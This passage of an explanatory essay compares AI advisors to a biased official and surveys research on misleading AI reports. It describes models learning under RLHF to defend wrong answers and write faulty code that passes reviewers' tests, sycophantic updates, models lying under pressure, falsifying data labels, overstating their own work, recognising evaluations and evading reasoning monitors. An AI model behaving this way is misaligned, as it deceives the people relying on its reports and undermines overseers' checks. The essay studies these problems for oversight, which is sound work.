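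They also assume that the decision-maker doesn't try to improve the program's reports by punishing bad ones, since one reader's reaction hardly affects a program with millions of users. A minister, by contrast, could influence her official by threatening never to trust him again.

### A fixed reporting rule

Calvano and colleagues' program cannot commit to a way of reporting, so its messages are cheap talk. Collina and colleagues hold that a language model is committed to a reporting rule, because the developer who releases it fixes its *weights*, the numbers that determine its output. On that view, the model is like the official who published his test before he studied the project.

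Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, work out how much a reader can gain from an AI system. In their model, the reader answers a list of yes-or-no questions and earns a point for each correct answer. The system knows all the answers and earns a point whenever she says yes.

Suppose she must judge whether each of ten barriers is good, and each has a 30 percent chance of being good. Without the system, she answers no every time and gets seven right on average. If the barriers are independent, the system does best by following the rule from the earlier persuasion example, which is to call every good barrier good, along with three in seven of the bad ones. With this advice, she still gets seven right on average.

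She may gain if the barriers are related, for instance because they stand on the same soil. A signal that makes her more hopeful about one barrier then also gives her information about the others, so the system cannot always get as many false yeses as before. But if she would get R₀ of n questions right on her own, under the system's best rule she gets at most (n + R₀)/2 right, or 8.5 out of 10 here. Her score can never rise by more than 50 percent, and the largest gain Yachbes and Tardos construct is about 26 percent.

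The calculation requires the overseer to know the system's reporting rule. Fixed weights commit the system to a rule without revealing it to her. Even the developer may not be able to read the rule from the weights, and testing shows only part of it. A biased system can exploit this ignorance, so the overseer may be less safe than the persuasion models predict.

### Reports that pass every check

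*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) drops the assumption that the reader knows the rule. She doesn't know whether her AI system is trying to help or harm her, but she can check its claims against what she already knows.

In their example, 40 percent of patients need a risky treatment. A doctor gains 1 point for each patient she treats who needs it and loses 1 for each she treats who doesn't. She gives the system new data that divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent, and asks how the data relates to their need for treatment. Suppose everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does. A helpful system tells her this, and she gains an average of 0.4 points per patient.

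A harmful system reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so the claim agrees with her records. She treats the whole larger group and loses 0.6 points per patient, when she would have lost nothing by treating nobody.

She can protect herself by limiting what the system can affect. If only a quarter of patients need treatment and she gives the system data that singles out 1 percent of them, it can cause needless treatment for at most that 1 percent. But this also means a helpful system can do little good. The more weight she puts on the worst case, the less data she should provide, starting with groups in which nearly everyone or hardly anyone needs treatment. An overseer who would lose her job after one disaster has reason to weigh the worst case heavily, so outcome accountability may lead her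 to use a good system too little. Fudenberg and Liang do not model this, and their harmful system is an extreme case because it does as much damage as it can without being caught.

### What the overseer can do that the minister could not

The minister had to take the official's motives as given, but an overseer can sometimes change what the system's training rewards. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing flattery. In the example with the raters, the correction subtracts 0.41 points from every answer that agrees with a mistaken user. The model would then agree 20 percent of the time, as it did before this training, however strongly it was optimized for the reward. The correction requires reliably detecting such answers during training, and a system can learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Most overseers also buy their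 systems from a company and have no say in the training.

Many copies of one system produce a large record. The minister sees one barrier, but a developer could collect thousands of forecasts on different projects and check how often those given a 60 percent chance succeeded. Luck matters little in such a record, so it resembles the forecasting tournament more than an official's career. The record still leaves out whatever nobody can observe, including the system's errors when it advises against good barriers and nobody builds them.

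A second copy of the same model also gives a poor second opinion, because it shares the first copy's training and most of its mistakes, whereas two officials might have different information and aims. This matters most when one copy judges another. Della Penna describes a marketplace in which a language model, in a single call, reads the proposals, picks a contractor, decides whether the work succeeded and sets the payment. Separate calls may not solve the problem, since in experiments models have recognised and favoured their own text. The judging copy could then give a good mark to a flattering report that misled the minister.

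### Who answers for the decision

The last condition is that results become known and the overseer answers for them. A minister still answers to parliament and the voters, whatever she consulted. The European Union's AI Act also requires systems it classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them during use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. SAIG's guide to Article 14 notes that the article mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

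Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). The European Commission's *Article 26* summary adds that deployers must monitor the system, report risks and incidents, and inform people when AI assists in decisions about them.

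None of this applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which deals with products that already have their own safety rules. A minister who asks a general chatbot about a flood barrier would probably fall outside both groups.

These duties mostly concern how people use a system. They require the overseer to be competent and to have the authority to intervene, but they do not make her post depend on how the decision turned out. In Tomori's model, excusing a minister who had followed a false report would have removed the official's reason to be honest. An AI system that gains nothing from the overseer keeping her post has no such reason in the first place. A parliament could therefore excuse an overseer who used a bad report carefully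 without making the reports any worse, as long as somebody else corrected or replaced the system.

To judge her in this way, parliament would need to know what the system told her. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the barrier failed in its third winter, the record of the advice might already be gone.

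## What tests show about AI reports and the people who read them

*Truthful AI Advisors* tested whether AI systems behave like the official by putting eight language models in his place in the basic model. Each language model received the state, its own bias and the payoffs, and then wrote one message. A statistical program played the minister, comparing a model's messages with the true states to work out the best decision after each message.

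On the flood barrier's scale, the biases ranged from €3 million to €36 million. The table gives a score for how much the reports reveal, from 0 for babbling to 1 for revealing the exact state. It leaves out one model, Llama-3.3-70B, which often didn't follow the required format.

| Bias (€ million) | Different reports possible in equilibrium | Score in the most informative equilibrium | Average score of the models |
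|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 24 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 36 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Left to themselves, the models typically stated the right sum plus their bias and didn't send coarse reports. A model with a bias of €12 million, for example, would report €132 million when the right sum was €120 million. A model with no bias reported the right sum. The reports were almost the same whether the instructions told the models to maximise their own payoff or stressed accuracy and honesty.

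The high scores therefore don't measure honesty. The official did the same thing when he expected the minister to take his figure at face value. A minister who knows the size of the bias can subtract it and recover the true figure, but one who believes the official's figure overspends every time. Each model sent its message without seeing how the reader had treated earlier ones, so the test cannot show whether the models would have exaggerated more, as the official did, once the reader began to correct for the bias.

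Coarse reports would not have helped the model in this test. When a model has a bias of €36 million and the reader has learned how to interpret its messages, reports that reveal everything lead to a budget €36 million from the model's ideal. With the two coarse reports of the equilibrium, the budget would typically be about €67 million from that ideal.

Some of the models could produce the equilibrium when given a hint. When told how many intervals the equilibrium had, the four newer models, which reason at length before answering, stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages. The four older models almost never did. But the formula is standard and was probably in the training data, so the newer models may have memorized it. When the hint gave an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly stated the true intervals instead, in 9 to 35 percent of messages.

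The first analysis of these answers was badly wrong. The program standing in for the minister read "Interval 7" as the number 7, which made GPT-5.5 appear to be telling her very little when it had stated the equilibrium almost perfectly. The researchers found the error only when they checked the actual messages.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) includes a game that resembles the case of the project that is either built or not. A seller who profits from every sale advises a buyer over 20 rounds, and in any single round the only equilibrium is babbling. The study tests how well language models predict people's choices in this and other games, which is a separate question from whether a model in the seller's position would tell the truth. However, an advisor that predicts its reader well is better placed to flatter her.

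### Reports that win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval would produce a bias even when nobody stated one to the models. They trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and in the second, it wrote a computer program. Human reviewers then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

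Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the first task. One was trained on ratings of arguments about such texts, and the other on the general preferences of people who compare chatbots online.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Reviewers' judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that reviewers accepted, before and after training |
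|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models got little or no better at either task. They learned to defend wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves.

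The programming task shows most clearly how this happened. In a pilot study, reviewers had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for any program that passed the two simplest tests available. After training, the model wrote faulty programs that passed all the tests the reviewers came up with, although it had never seen them. Its programs also became harder to read, which made the reviewers depend more on their tests.

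The reviewers answered for outcomes in a small way, which gave them a reason to be careful. For the questions, they earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work than on the original's and wrote slightly more tests. The reviewers still accepted more errors.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled reviewers much less often. This supports the idea that training rewards can bias an AI advisor even when it has no stake in the decision.

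Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors by looking for patterns in a model's internal activity. The method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead by itself. Success with planted faults is therefore weak evidence that an overseer could work out her advisor's reporting rule from its weights.

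These models were small and are now several generations old. A minister would also spend more than ten minutes on a report about a flood barrier, but that report would be much longer, and a flood barrier is much harder to test than a short program.

### The flattering update of April 2025

A similar problem reached the public on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model praised users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

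The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had a specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

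This is a company's account of its own mistake, and OpenAI called it an early assessment. It does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that developers and customers will keep honest systems and drop the others, because trial users choosing between systems favoured the flattering one.

OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release. The problem was caught quickly because a flattering tone is visible in a single conversation, and millions of people were having them. Flattering advice about a flood barrier could go unnoticed until there was a flood. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, but training can still reward flattery. The public reward models in the 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues still often favoured it.

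### When someone wants the system to lie

A false report may be a mistake or a lie, and comparing it with the facts does not show which. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. It first establishes what a model believes by asking it in a neutral setting. It then puts the model in a situation that encourages a different answer and checks whether the model contradicts its earlier one.

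The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), they put pressure on the model in six ways. In some, private instructions give the model a fact and encourage it to tell the user something different. Others ask it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, to invent figures, or to stand by something false that it has already written.

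Ren and colleagues found that larger models knew more but were no more honest. Many leading models lied often when pressed, even though they had done well on earlier tests of truthfulness, which had mostly measured knowledge. This matters to a minister because a better-informed advisor doesn't help her if he misreports what he knows.

The models tested in early 2025 have since been replaced, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The distinction remains more useful, and it also helps identify a source of bias that the official did not have. Whoever writes an AI system's instructions can give it an interest in the minister's decision in a few sentences. If a construction firm supplies the system, the firm may write those instructions.

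Training can reduce deception under pressure, but it is hard to tell by how much. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI trained models to reason about rules against hidden misbehaviour before acting. For OpenAI's o3, the rate of hidden misbehaviour in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, and further experiments showed that recognising this made them behave better, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

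### How GPT-6 Astra reports its own work

The same doubt applies to the newest results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of whether Astra, released in September 2026, tells users the truth about what it has done. One set uses programming tasks chosen to elicit false claims, such as a claim to have checked the work. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made misleading claims four times as often as Astra. In another test, a search tool needed for the task was broken, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra.

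Astra clearly improved on Sol by these ratios, but an overseer can't use them to estimate how often Astra misleads her, because the tasks were unusually likely to prompt deception and OpenAI ran them without the instructions against deception that its products normally include.

OpenAI also had both models redo the last step of 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools. A monitoring program flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. It flagged minor problems far more often, in 13.6 percent of tasks for Astra and 19.5 percent for Sol. These included overstating confidence and claiming more success than the work deserved. Minor problems may matter more for advice, because an official who says "90 percent" when he means 60 can change what a minister decides to build without breaking any security rule.

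Apollo Research tested a nearly finished version of Astra for three days. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing, though the earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases. Students in Gneezy's experiment likewise lied less when the lie cost the other person more. But in some of the runs with false labels, Astra repeated the false claim to a human or withheld a correction when questioned afterwards.

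Apollo did not think the low rates were strong evidence about Astra either way. In 41 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51 percent at the highest, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation. An advisor that can tell when it is being tested undermines the test, just as an official who can predict which of his reports will be audited defeats the purpose of random audits.

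In OpenAI's own simulation, Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of tasks, and Sol in 2.8 percent. Excluding the cases where either model openly suspected a test, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it in writing.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that it has become harder for overseers to check a report against the reasoning that led to it. Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain evidence of misbehaviour, and when researchers told Astra to evade the programs that monitor its reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. The newest system appears to misreport its work less often, but its overseers have become less able to confirm this.

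OpenAI designed and ran most of these tests, and it sells the product they evaluate. Della Penna's warning about advisors who influence how their own advice is judged also applies to developers. Outside tests such as Apollo's are therefore more valuable than their three-day length would suggest.

### A separate reward for confessing

The models of paid advice gave a reason to keep an official's reward for accuracy separate from his other interests. OpenAI tried something similar in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). In its method, a model first answers the user and then, when asked, writes a second report, the *confession*, on whether its answer followed the instructions and where it took shortcuts.

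A separate reward model grades the confession only for honesty, and this grade has no effect on the reward for the answer. Suppose a model earns 1 point for an answer that looks right, whether or not it cheated, and another for an honest confession. A model that cheats keeps both points if it admits cheating, while denying it would risk the second point and gain nothing on the first.

The OpenAI researchers Barak, Wu, Chen and Joglekar, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line where a wrongdoer can report himself, collect a reward and keep what he gained from the offence. A developer can offer those terms to a model during training, but no parliament could offer them to an official for long.

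In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It couldn't easily count the words, so it wrote a number after each sentence to make the letter look correct. In its confession, it wrote that the sentences did not have the required lengths.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. That average includes cases in which it did nothing wrong. If the model misbehaved in 60 percent of cases, it failed to confess about 7 percent of its violations, but if it misbehaved in only 20 percent, it failed to confess 22 percent. So an overseer can't judge from this figure alone how far to trust a confession that reports no problems.

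In a further experiment, OpenAI trained the model with a weak grader that it could fool. The model's answers got worse while their scores went up, much as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The same grader scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, and by the end of training they reported nearly all of the model's violations. OpenAI thinks this is because it is easier for a model to give a true account with evidence than to invent a false one that convinces the grader. Early results also suggest that confessions work even when the model writes down no reasoning. This could make them useful for a system like Astra, whose reasoning has become less revealing, but OpenAI's results come from an older model.

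Most of the failures occurred because the model was confused or did not detect its mistake. A confession therefore cannot correct an error the model has not detected. If it has misread the soil survey, it will honestly confirm that its report on the barrier is sound.

OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept with little training behind it. The method also depends on developers not lowering the model's main reward because of what it confesses. A developer who used confessions to find and punish bad answers would give the model a reason to hide them again. Confessions report misconduct but don't prevent it, so the minister still has to decide what to do with a report when the model that wrote it has admitted cutting corners.

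### Readers who meet a better persuader

The effect of a biased report depends on how the reader responds to it. In the models, the minister discounts whatever her advisor has an interest in saying. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests how people respond to an AI system whose only task is to persuade them.

British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The last row of the table covers debaters who had returned for about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

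| Human persuaders | Shift towards the policy, compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's persuasive advantage came mostly from quantity. It wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

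Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether readers felt that the persuader, human or AI, had made things up.

In the basic model, an advisor who wants the project built whatever the facts has no influence on the minister. These AI systems argued for an assigned position and moved people by roughly 13 points. The comparison isn't quite fair to the theory, which assumes the minister can't check the advisor's claims, because an argument can contain facts that readers can check. But these readers couldn't tell true claims from false ones, so they weren't checking much. A minister like them would be closer to the trusting reader who builds every project than to the one who draws the right conclusion from each report.

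The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among readers who knew more about an issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). The AI's effect also faded considerably with time, though that is of little use to a minister who signs a contract the week after reading a report. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared.

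In a separate experiment with real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than people who'd had a neutral chat, and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more. The effect on a new donation decision was gone about four and a half months later.

None of these readers had to answer to anyone for their opinions, and most had never studied the question. A minister, by contrast, has staff, documents and more than 14 minutes. She could also limit the length of reports she accepts. A length limit made the AI less persuasive in this experiment, but it would also remove useful facts from an honest report.

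### Readers who must answer for the result

These readers might have done better if they had faced consequences, though the classic evidence for this is older than language models. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, studied two errors people make with automated aids: missing a problem because the aid did not point it out, and following the aid when better evidence contradicts it. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made both errors less often.

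This supports the hope that overseers are more careful when they answer for outcomes. But the aid in that study had not learned from the people who used it. Wen and colleagues paid reviewers more for correct judgements, and the reviewers tried as hard as before, but they accepted more errors because training had fitted the reports to the kind of checks that people make. Care helps most against mistakes that haven't been selected to be hard to spot. The two experiments can't settle the point, because they differ in too many other ways and Wen and colleagues had no group of reviewers with nothing at stake.

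No published experiment appears to have varied what an overseer answers for and then measured how honest her AI system's reports were. The closest experiments varied the system's reward instead. *RLHS*, described earlier, changed the point at which raters judged the advice, and Wen and colleagues changed whether training rewarded approval or correctness. These changes in reward altered the reports, but the reader's stakes stayed the same.

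An overseer's stake in the outcome could affect the system through the ratings she gives. To test this, researchers could pay one group of raters according to how their decisions turn out and another group a flat fee, train a copy of the same model on each group's ratings, and compare each copy's reports with the information it has. Careful ratings alone may not be enough to make reports truthful. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on judgments from people who had no time limit and were told to do their best. The model trained with that reward model still became better at getting wrong answers accepted.
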